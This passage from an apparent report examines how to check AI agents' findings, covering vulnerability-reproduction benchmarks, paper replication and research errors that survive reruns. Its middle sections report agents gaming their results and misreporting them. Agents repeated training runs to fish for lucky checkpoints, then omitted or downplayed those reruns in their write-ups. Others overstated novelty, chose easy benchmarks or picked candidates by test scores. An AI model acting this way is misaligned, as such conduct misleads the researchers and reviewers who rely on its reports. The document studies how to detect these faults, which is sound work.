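Switching to the strict test prevents 63 false reports but misses another 75 real flaws. An outsider who reports flaws to volunteer maintainers should probably accept those misses, since false reports take up other people's time. A company that scans its own code may prefer the loose test, because its own staff handle the false reports and an attacker could exploit any flaw it misses.

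A team can also run both tests. If every finding that passes the strict test also passes the loose one, 138 findings pass only the loose test. Of these, 75 (54%) are real, so checking them is a much better use of an expert's time than checking findings that fail both tests.

Requiring an exploit has a similar effect. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system found 1,724 flaws in the Linux kernel and used 948 of them to gain administrator access. The other 776 may include both false alarms and real flaws that are harmless by themselves or that the system couldn't exploit. Similarly, more than half of the flaws that *Antiproof* proved with a crash had no proof of exploitability.

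### How well agents reproduce known vulnerabilities

Measuring a reproducer's success rate requires claims already known to be true. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,507 such claims from 188 open-source projects. Each describes a flaw that Google's fuzzing service, OSS-Fuzz, had found and developers had since fixed. For every flaw, the researchers had an input that crashes the program, and they reran it on the versions before and after the fix to check that it still worked.

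In the benchmark's standard setting, called level 1, the agent receives the unfixed source code and a short description of the flaw, but not the input. It can submit inputs, see what happens and try again. The input has to pass the test on both the flawed and the repaired version. Because all the flaws are real, every failure means a gate would have discarded a true claim. Human experts need about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report, according to an earlier study cited by Wang and colleagues.

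In 2025, the best agents reproduced about 20% of claims. On the same claims, GPT-5 scored 22.0% with extended reasoning and 7.7% without it. By May 2026, Microsoft's MDASH had reached 88.45%, about five points ahead of the next entry. If 30% of candidate claims are true and 1% of false ones pass, a claim that an agent fails to reproduce still has a 26% chance of being true when the agent reproduces 20% of true claims. The chance falls to 5% when the agent reproduces 88.45% of them. A failed reproduction is therefore much stronger evidence against a claim of this type than it was a year earlier.

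In June, Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* (2026) gave a score of 96.5%. This figure counts any crash, including crashes from flaws other than the one in the description, so it isn't comparable with the 88.45%. The article is more useful for its account of the 52 tasks that the new version of MDASH still failed:

| Stage | Failures | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning | 8 | MDASH did not find the flaw, sometimes because the description was too vague |
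| Validation | 10 | MDASH found the flaw, but its reviewing agents rejected it as a false positive |
| Proof | 34 | MDASH could not produce a working input |

So in 44 of the 52 cases, MDASH had identified the right flaw but lost it later. Many of the failed proofs involved fonts, PDFs, video or other files with a complicated structure, where an input has to be valid enough for the program to accept it and still trigger the flaw. Some inputs crashed MDASH's own copy of the program but not the benchmark's copy, which had different build settings. Sometimes the agents ran out of time before they had built the program.

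One of the ten wrong rejections came from vague wording. The scanning agent had correctly noticed that a program could use memory after releasing it, but it wrote only that there was a "risk if any destructor or cleanup code attempts to free" the memory. The reviewing agents looked for code that would do this, didn't find it, and rejected the claim. When Microsoft repeated the task with newer models, GPT-5.5 identified the line that releases the memory, which gave the reviewers a specific line to check.

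Newer models produced a crash in 19 to 23 of the 52 tasks, depending on the model. The flaws had not changed, so around 40% of the failures were due more to the reproducer than to the claims. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber reproduced a flaw in an audio decoder. It added code that displayed a critical value inside the program, then kept changing the input until the value exceeded 128.

Some failures come from the benchmark itself. In the May results, MDASH's agents had written sound inputs in one fuzzing tool's format when the task expected another's. In *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, the security company depthfirst also reports finding descriptions that did not match the official fix, and it doubts that the difference between 90% and 95% still means much. When Wang and colleagues checked the descriptions of 300 tasks by hand, about 4% did not meet their standard, which is roughly the share of tasks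 that MDASH still fails.

CyberGym's scores probably overstate how many true findings would pass a gate in ordinary use. The benchmark contains only memory errors and similar faults that a sanitizer can detect in C and C++ programs. The researchers also removed every flaw that they could not reproduce themselves, which will have excluded many that depend on timing. The benchmark's descriptions come from developers who had already fixed the flaw, while a gate has to work with an agent's own hypothesis. Because all the claims are true, the benchmark can't measure how many false ones would pass.

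*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a later and broader test from the same research group, covers the whole process from discovery to patch for 920 flaws in 139 projects. The best model scored 80.36% in November on Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), a different benchmark for finding and fixing security bugs. That score measures more than reproduction, so it can't replace s in the formula.

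### Rebuilding published results without the code

In April 2026, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues ran a similar test for social science in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*. They chose 48 papers in economics and political science whose results human researchers had already reproduced with the original code. The agents had to recreate those results without the code.

A language model extracted a description of the methods from each paper and copied its tables without the numbers. The agents received the description, the blank tables and the original data, and wrote new programs to fill in the tables. An ordinary program then compared each cell with the published value. The agents could not see the paper because, in early trials, agents that could see the results often copied them.

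How often the agents succeeded depends on how close a result has to be. The best combination, GPT-5.4 in the agent framework OpenCode, did as follows on regression coefficients, which estimate how strongly one thing is related to another:

| Standard for success | Share of the coefficients it produced |
|---|---|
| Same sign as the original | 91% |
| Within the original's 95% confidence interval | Over 80% |
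| Within 2% of the original | 43% |

A check requiring a match within 2% would reject more than half of these results, all of which humans had reproduced. But a matching sign is weak evidence, because always guessing "positive" would have been right 68% of the time. The percentages also leave out coefficients the agent never produced. Counting those as failures would reduce the share with the right sign from 91% to about 74%.

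Kohler and colleagues used another agent to trace the failures to their causes. The largest group came from papers that described their methods incompletely or differently from the code. One paper didn't explain how its data coded party membership. One agent assumed that 100 meant Democrats and another correctly assumed 200, so the same gap led to a much worse result for the first agent. Mistakes by the agents were the next largest group, and missing data also caused a substantial share.

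Many of the largest errors were only differences in units. For example, a paper would give an amount in dollars while the data were in cents, so the comparison program counted a correct answer as wrong by a factor of 100.

The researchers also ran two of the agents three times on 20 of the papers. The overall grade for a table was usually stable, but about half of the coefficients differed significantly between two runs of the same agent. One failed attempt is therefore poor evidence against a particular number. Further attempts are affordable, at $1 to $8 per paper for the agents whose costs the researchers recorded.

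Machine learning experiments are harder to repeat with little time and computing power. Replica, which Falck and colleagues released in August 2026, is a set of 310 tasks in which an agent recreates figures from 100 well-known papers. For each task, the agent has 60 minutes and one-seventh of a powerful graphics chip. If the original experiment needs more than that, the agent should run the most faithful small version it can.

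Replica's judge, a language model, scores each attempt from 0 to 1 on five questions, including whether the experiment tests the paper's claim and whether the agent acted honestly. These scores therefore don't give a simple success rate. A low score could mean that the agent did poor work, that the paper left out a detail, or that the effect doesn't appear at such a small scale.

The comparison between agents shows that at least some failures come from the agent rather than the paper. Falck and colleagues trained a fairly small model, Faraday, to plan replications and hand the programming to GPT-5.5. It outperformed both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 working alone on 73% of the machine learning tasks and on 60% of the tasks from other sciences, which it had not trained on. Its average improvement on the tasks from other sciences was modest, at 6% over Claude and 8% over GPT-5.5. But every agent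 had the same papers and computing limits, so the gain must have come from better decisions about the experiment.

### Experiments that take months

In laboratory science, requiring reproduction before a claim is reported can delay it for months or years. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how the microbiologist José Penadés and colleagues spent most of a decade working out how some bacteria spread resistance to antibiotics. In 2024, Penadés described the problem to the company's agent Co-Scientist. Within two days it returned five possible explanations, and the one it ranked highest was the team's unpublished answer.

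Penadés recognised the answer immediately only because the team had already done the experiments. A laboratory that hadn't done them would have had to test the explanations. If each took six months, testing what the agent produced in two days would take two and a half years.

Robots can run experiments through the night, but cells still take time to grow and chemical reactions take time to finish. Robotic laboratories are also expensive and suit only some fields. In laboratories where people run the experiments, much of what makes an experiment work is also never written down. A biologist may know from years of practice how to keep a difficult cell line alive. If another laboratory repeats the published steps without that skill and its cells die, the failure doesn't show whether the claim is true.

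Even a properly run experiment may not settle whether a claim is true. Gary Peltz of Stanford University tested five existing drugs against liver scarring. Peltz chose two of them, and the AI agent Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on living human liver cells, both of Peltz's choices and one of the agent's failed, while the agent's other two succeeded. The three drugs that failed are now less promising, but one of them might still work at a different dose or in a whole organ.

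Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues concluded in *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (July 2026) that checking a candidate discovery had become harder than producing one. Agents had proposed several treatments that later worked in the laboratory, but people had run the physical experiments every time. The researchers knew of no system that had made a new discovery and confirmed it experimentally without human help. If laboratories had withheld every untested hypothesis, nobody outside them could have helped with the testing, so it makes little sense to require confirmation before reporting hypotheses that need physical experiments.

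### Discard, hold or report with a label

A team that couldn't reproduce a claim can discard it, hold it for another attempt, or report it with a "failed reproduction" label.

Discarding claims that fail to reproduce takes the least work, and Cloudflare does this for findings without a working test. With 1,000 candidates and a reproducer that confirms 80% of true findings, this rule loses 60 true findings and spares the maintainers 693 false ones. The rule is reasonable when the agents can easily search again, because a later run may find a lost flaw with better evidence. It is a poor rule for research claims that were likely to be true before the attempt.

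Holding a failed claim makes sense when the reproducer may improve. The best of Microsoft's newer models produced a crash for 23 of the 52 tasks that MDASH had failed. If a retry did equally well on the 60 true findings in the example, it would reproduce about 26 of them. But the team would have to retry all 753 failed claims to recover those 26, and an attacker could find the same flaws in the meantime. A held claim needs a date for the next attempt and a note of what is missing, because without these it is in effect discarded.

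Reporting the failed claims with a label shifts the work of assessing them to the recipient. Elastic's engineers need at least half an hour to assess a typical report. At that rate, the 753 failed claims would take about 376 hours, or more than six hours for each real flaw, compared with about half an hour per real flaw for the claims that passed. Few maintainers would agree to that, and far fewer reports overwhelmed curl's maintainers.

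With the 40% reproducer, checking the failed claims would take about two and a half hours per real flaw, which could be worthwhile for software where a single flaw would do great damage. For research claims that start with a 70% chance of being true, most of those that fail reproduction are still true, and other scientists may have the data or equipment that the first team lacked. A label is the best choice for these claims, provided that people who cite them repeat it.

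The best response to a failed reproduction seems to depend on why it failed. If the test ran in the right environment, reached the relevant code and found nothing, the team can usually discard the claim, unless the flaw depends on timing, in which case the team should try many more times. If the test never ran because a file, a device or a login was missing, the claim is as likely to be true as it was before, and the team should hold it. If the test would take months or cost more than the team can afford, the team can report the claim, labelled as unreproduced, so that somebody else can test it.

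The label should describe the attempt, because a maintainer can do little with the word "unverified". If the report says the agent sent 1,000 packets to a default Windows installation without causing a crash, someone who runs a VPN server can see what to try next.

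## Which research errors survive a successful rerun?

An agent can run an honest experiment, report it accurately and still reach a wrong conclusion. It may have trained its model on the test data, chosen an easy benchmark or an unsuitable metric, reported only its best run, or concluded more than the results support. Rerunning the same code repeats the error along with the result. Comparing the paper with the code may not help either, because the paper can describe the code accurately.

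### The best of 20 seeds

Suppose an agent tests a new training method that is really no better than the baseline, the older method it is supposed to beat. It runs the new method with 20 random seeds. The scores average out to the baseline's score, with a standard deviation of one point from seed to seed. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the expected gain of the best of n seeds is

E(best of n) = σ ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

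where σ is the standard deviation, φ(x) is the height of the normal curve at x and Φ(x) is the chance that a single draw falls below x. With 20 seeds and a standard deviation of one point, the answer is about 1.9 points. The more seeds the agent tries, the better a useless method looks:

| Seeds tried | Average gain of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.2 points |
| 20 | 1.9 points |
| 100 | 2.5 points |
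| 1,000 | 3.2 points |

If the agent reports only the best seed, every rerun with that seed on the same hardware and software gives the same 1.9-point gain. Across 20 new seeds, the average gain would fall between −0.44 and 0.44 points about 95% of the time.

Five fresh seeds would usually expose a false gain of this size, but confirming a small, real gain takes many more. With 20 seeds, the average has a standard error of 0.22 points, so an improvement of 0.3 points is hard to tell from luck. With 200 seeds, the standard error falls to 0.07. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a comparison of AI models that tried to speed up the training of an image classifier, ran each solution 200 times.

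*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes two agents that relied on this kind of luck. The research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a new technique for post-training, the further training a language model receives after its initial training. Epoch compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper.

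When the agents struggled to make progress, both repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. Their logs show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Retesting the saved models would probably have produced the same inflated scores.

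Fable 5's technique turned out to give no improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. At similar training times, and without the gains from reruns, it achieved 15%.

Both write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were. They described the mechanisms in detail but barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them, even though the models' reasoning referred to it. SDPO was probably in the training data of two newer models. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, got the best score with a method based on part of SDPO and didn't mention the source. A rerun can't test a claim of novelty, so somebody who knows the field has to read the paper. This evidence comes from a single task, so it can't show how often agents exaggerate elsewhere.

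### Four faults in two AI scientists

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source AI scientists, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2, for selective reporting and three other faults. Conferences had begun to accept papers written entirely by AI, as Kasirzadeh explains in the talk *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, and the researchers wanted to know whether the systems behind such papers follow sound scientific methods.

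It is hard to prove that a choice in a real research task was wrong, because there may be good reasons to prefer one dataset or metric over another. So the researchers invented a task in which a program classifies sequences of coloured shapes according to a rule. This let them control the difficulty, the metrics and the errors in the data.

The test of benchmark choice used 20 datasets at five levels of difficulty, and each system planned a study 1,000 times. When AI Scientist v2 could see the best existing score for each dataset, it named a benchmark in 350 of its plans, and 47% of the benchmarks it named were easy. Without those scores, 18% were easy, close to the 20% expected from random choice. A high score on an easy benchmark is real and will survive any number of reruns, but it exaggerates how well the method works in general. Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy datasets,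 but about 80% of the time it chose the first four on the list, however the list was ordered.

The second test concerned data leakage, which happens when information from the test data reaches the training process. Suppose a model is right on 80% of examples it has never seen, but a fifth of the test examples were also in its training data and it has memorised their answers. Its score will be

0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 80% = 84%

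and a rerun will return the same 84%. On new data the score drops back to 80%.

To detect leakage, the researchers secretly gave 20% or 30% of the examples a wrong label at random. Since nobody can predict random errors, a method that has not seen the test labels should score no more than about 80% or 70%. Across 40 runs, neither system leaked data in the way the researchers had defined. Even so, four of AI Scientist v2's 20 runs reported accuracies between 97% and 100%, which the science magazine Undark (2026) points out was impossible with the errors in the data. In these runs the system had used a smaller or invented dataset, which an audit of the code can find. Comparing a score with a known ceiling is a useful first check because it requires only the paper, but researchers seldom know the ceiling for real data.

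For the test of metrics, the systems could use two equally valid measures of accuracy. One gave more weight to sequences with many different shapes, and the other to sequences with many different colours. The researchers added errors to the test data that lowered one measure or the other, to see whether the systems would report only the higher one.

There was no sign that the agents chose measures to flatter their results, but their choices were still arbitrary. When the instructions listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, even when it was the less flattering one. When the colour measure came first, it usually reported both. AI Scientist v2 reported neither in 16 of 40 runs and used others, such as the F1 score. A reader who saw only the final paper wouldn't know that the order of the measures in the instructions had affected which ones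 were reported.

The last test concerned what the paper calls post-hoc selection bias. Machine learning researchers normally split their data into training data to fit a model, validation data to choose between versions, and test data for a single final measurement. If they instead choose the version with the best test score, luck inflates that score, as it does for the best of 20 seeds. If five versions are equally good and their test scores vary by a standard deviation of one point, the best will look about 1.2 points better than it is.

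Each system picked the best of five candidate projects, 200 times in all. In the normal condition, the candidate with the best training and validation results also had the best test result. The researchers then reversed the order of the test results and left everything else unchanged:

| Candidate picked | Agent Laboratory, normal | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, normal | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
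|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 49.0% |

Both systems evidently used the test results to choose a candidate. If a system switches to whichever candidate has the best test score, that score is no longer a fair measurement. A careful person might distrust a candidate that does well in validation and badly in the test, since that can be a sign of a programming mistake, but the right response would be to look for the mistake or collect new test data.

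The experiments used models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3-mini for AI Scientist v2's code, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. But the Epoch experiment shows that the temptation remains.

### Detecting the faults from logs and code

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah also measured how much better an auditor detects faults when it sees more than the paper. For each fault, they collected 200 projects, 100 with it and 100 without, and asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to tell them apart. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

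| Fault | Correct from the paper alone | Correct from the paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The model did little better than guessing when it had only the paper. That is expected for selective reporting, because a paper that leaves out 19 disappointing runs looks just like a paper about a single good run. The researchers recommend that journals and conferences require complete logs and code with every AI-written submission.

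With logs and code, the better auditor found 78% of the faults but also flagged 30% of the sound projects. In the test, where half the projects had a fault, 72% of its warnings were right. If only one project in ten had a fault, 22% would be right, so a warning is a reason to look at the project more closely but not to reject it. The researchers had planted some of the misused metrics and leaks, and planted faults may be easier or harder to detect than natural ones.

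### Conclusions that the data do not support

For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 to spend on the model. People who had worked on the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, even though the agents had reported their work honestly and supplied code to reproduce every result.

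The paper that scored 1 was about models that make predictions from tables of data. The agent had to find a way to detect when new data differ from the data that such a model was meant for. It considered six approaches and ruled them all out within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. It then argued that signals from inside the model could not reveal the difference at all, which the reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap".

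A short calculation shows why. Suppose that one in five possible signals would work and that the agent picks six at random. The chance that all six fail is

0.8⁶ ≈ 26%

so six failures are quite likely even when many working signals exist. The agent's code would show the same six failures on every rerun, and an auditor would find that the paper described them correctly. The mistake is in the step from "these six failed" to "none can work", which isn't in the code.

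The other paper was about the structure of language models' personas and how to control them. Its reviewer, David Africa, objected to traits that appeared hand-picked and to "a weak and potentially circular measure". The agent's own AI reviewer had noticed a similar problem. The agent had trained a model to adopt a harmless tone, tested whether it would then take harmful actions, and found that it didn't. That result was close to true by definition, so the agent learned very little from the test.

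AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of designing better experiments. In fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' built-in reviewer never accepted a draft. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have had the same record, and these rejections don't establish that a model can review papers as well as an expert.

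Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. The researchers disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. A repeat of one study with GPT-5.6 Sol had many of the same weaknesses, but that agent found and used data with real changes, while the earlier agents had mostly relied on artificial ones.

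### Experiments designed to refute the claim

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, propose that agents should spend their effort trying to break claims. They contrast data analysis with programming, where an agent can run tests after every change to eliminate wrong versions. When an agent analyses a fixed dataset, each new choice of method adds another possible result, and only a new experiment can eliminate the wrong ones.

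Their demonstration used a US health survey from 2017–2018. They told one agent to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and another to find no connection. Both had to use methods that an epidemiologist could defend, but they could choose which people to include, which other factors to adjust for and how to calculate the scores. Each agent found what it had to find. The figures below are changes in a depression score that runs from 0 to 27, for every additional 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre of blood:

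| Instruction | Estimated change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Find a connection | −0.045 | −0.068 to −0.023 |
| Find no connection | +0.005 | −0.050 to +0.060 |

A rerun would confirm both analyses. Their numbers are compatible, although Fa and Culjak call the conclusions conflicting. The second agent's interval includes the first agent's estimate, so its analysis was too imprecise to rule out the connection that the first agent reported. The effect is also tiny. The example shows how easily an agent can choose the conclusion, but it doesn't show how often an agent would do this without being told, because both agents were instructed to.

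Fa and Culjak want every such claim to come with the best attempt to refute it. Researchers could once excuse skipping this step because it took too much time, but an agent that can produce an analysis with little effort can produce the counter-analysis just as easily. Reviewers could also have their own agents attack a submission's main claim. They would treat a result as a hypothesis until an experiment has confirmed it.

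An attempt at refutation overturned the main claim of one of the agent-written papers that Kirgis and colleagues studied. After an AI reviewer demanded stronger evidence, the agent working on personas tested a rival method with the same amount of training. Rerunning the agent's earlier experiments would not have overturned the claim, because they didn't include this comparison.

Criticism may do more good before an experiment than after it. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a critic agent raised 21 to 26 points in each run while another agent planned its study. In every run, the criticism changed how the planning agent would measure or compare its results. In one, the agent agreed to set its thresholds on data from earlier years and test them on later years, to keep the test data separate. In another, it accepted that one of its expected results was mathematically certain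 and therefore not a finding. These changes affected the study design, while the agents in the Kirgis study mostly reworded finished papers. The tasks were too different for a firm comparison.

There is a difficulty with asking agents for refutations, which is that an agent with enough freedom to support any claim also has enough freedom to attack any claim, or to choose attacks that will fail. If it runs 20 independent tests of a true claim, and each has a 5% chance of contradicting the claim by accident, the chance of at least one false refutation is

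1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Someone therefore needs to decide which tests will count, and what result would refute the claim, before the agent sees any results.

Statistics offers a partial solution. Fa and Culjak point to POPPER, a system whose agents design a series of tests for a hypothesis and combine the results as e-values. An e-value measures evidence for the hypothesis and averages at most 1 if the hypothesis is false. If the series is properly designed, the agent can multiply the e-values from successive tests, and the product for a false hypothesis has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however many tests the agent runs. POPPER did about as well as bioinformaticians with doctorates in a fraction of the time, but it works only with existing databases. If the database is biased, every test can share the bias, and the 5% limit no longer holds for the claim about the world.

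Requiring experiments is also too strict for some fields. Astronomers can't experiment on stars, and economists can rarely experiment on whole countries. They can still test a claim on observations made after the agent stated it, which at least prevents the agent from fitting its analysis to those observations.

### Agents that ignore their own evidence

If agents routinely failed to revise their beliefs, there would be more reason to have someone else run experiments that could refute their claims. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, looked for this failure in more than 25,000 runs using three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B) across eight areas, from simulating molecules to identifying unknown chemicals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also labelled the steps in the agents' logs, such as forming a hypothesis,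 gathering evidence or changing a belief, and marked which steps depended on which.

In 68% of the logs, the agent obtained evidence but didn't use it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis that it never tested. It revised a belief because of contrary evidence in only 26%, and it ran several independent tests of the same hypothesis in 7%. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that this process can't justify the results, even when they are correct, and that scoring only the final answers can't detect the problem.

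Some of these figures look worse than they are. The rate of unused evidence was highest, at 82%, in tasks with a known procedure, where an agent may have no reason to discuss every normal-looking output. It was 60% in tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses. An agent also has no reason to revise its first hypothesis if that hypothesis is right. The labels depend on what the agent wrote down, and a model can use evidence without mentioning it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also labelled the reasoning in its own runs.

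A more basic objection is that a test that doesn't depend on an agent's reasoning can later support a badly reasoned claim. If an agent guesses which chemical is in a sample and two independent laboratory tests give the same answer, nobody needs to trust the guess. The study therefore supports testing agents' claims more than it supports dismissing them.

The models are now old, and newer ones seem more careful. Clark, who writes a newsletter on AI research, describes a test in which agents had to interpret heat measurements with a simulator that might be wrong, for example by leaving out heat that escapes through the sides of the sample. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 coped reliably at their normal settings by checking where the simulator was accurate. The Claude 5.5 models coped only at their highest reasoning setting, and older models didn't manage it at all. This is only one kind of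 problem, but it requires an agent to notice that its evidence contradicts its assumptions.

The older study suggests that rerunning the agent, as well as its code, is a useful check. In the hardest tasks, such as working out a molecule's structure from its spectra, the chance that all of four to six independent attempts would succeed was below 5%. An agent that starts again from the same question and data may therefore reach a different conclusion, even if the code from its first attempt keeps returning the same one. If separate attempts disagree, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because attempts by the same model may share its mistakes.

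### Which test exposes which error

No single test covers all these errors, and each test has its own blind spot:

| Error | Test most likely to expose it | When that test fails |
|---|---|---|
| A lucky seed | New seeds | Every run uses the same leaked or unusual data |
| Many attempts but only the best reported | A record of every run | The agent can leave runs out of the record |
| Test data used in training | New data | The new data overlap with the old, for example by including the same patients |
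| An easy benchmark | New data that somebody else chose | The new data are just as easy |
| A badly chosen metric | An expert's reading | The expert has the same habits as the field |
| An analysis that could have gone either way | An experiment designed to refute the claim | The agent picks a test that the claim is sure to pass |
| A conclusion broader than the data | An expert's reading | The expert doesn't know the subject well enough |
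| An old idea presented as new | An expert's reading | The expert doesn't know the earlier work |

Rerunning an experiment with a new seed changes random parts of training, such as the order in which a model sees its examples, but usually keeps the same test questions. Such a rerun doesn't show how much the score depends on which questions were chosen. For a model with 80% accuracy on 1,000 questions, that choice gives the score a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. If an agent has repeatedly adjusted a method to suit those questions, the method can keep its advantage under every new seed but lose it on a fresh set of questions.

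Checking the record of every run is often the easiest test because it needs no new experiments. In the example with 20 seeds, a list of all the scores would show that the method gains nothing on average. The software that starts the runs should record them, since an agent's own account can leave runs out, as GPT-5.6 Sol's did.

Expert review is the hardest test to scale up. In the Kirgis study, reviewing a paper in depth took days and required people who had already worked on the same question, so the study could cover only two papers.
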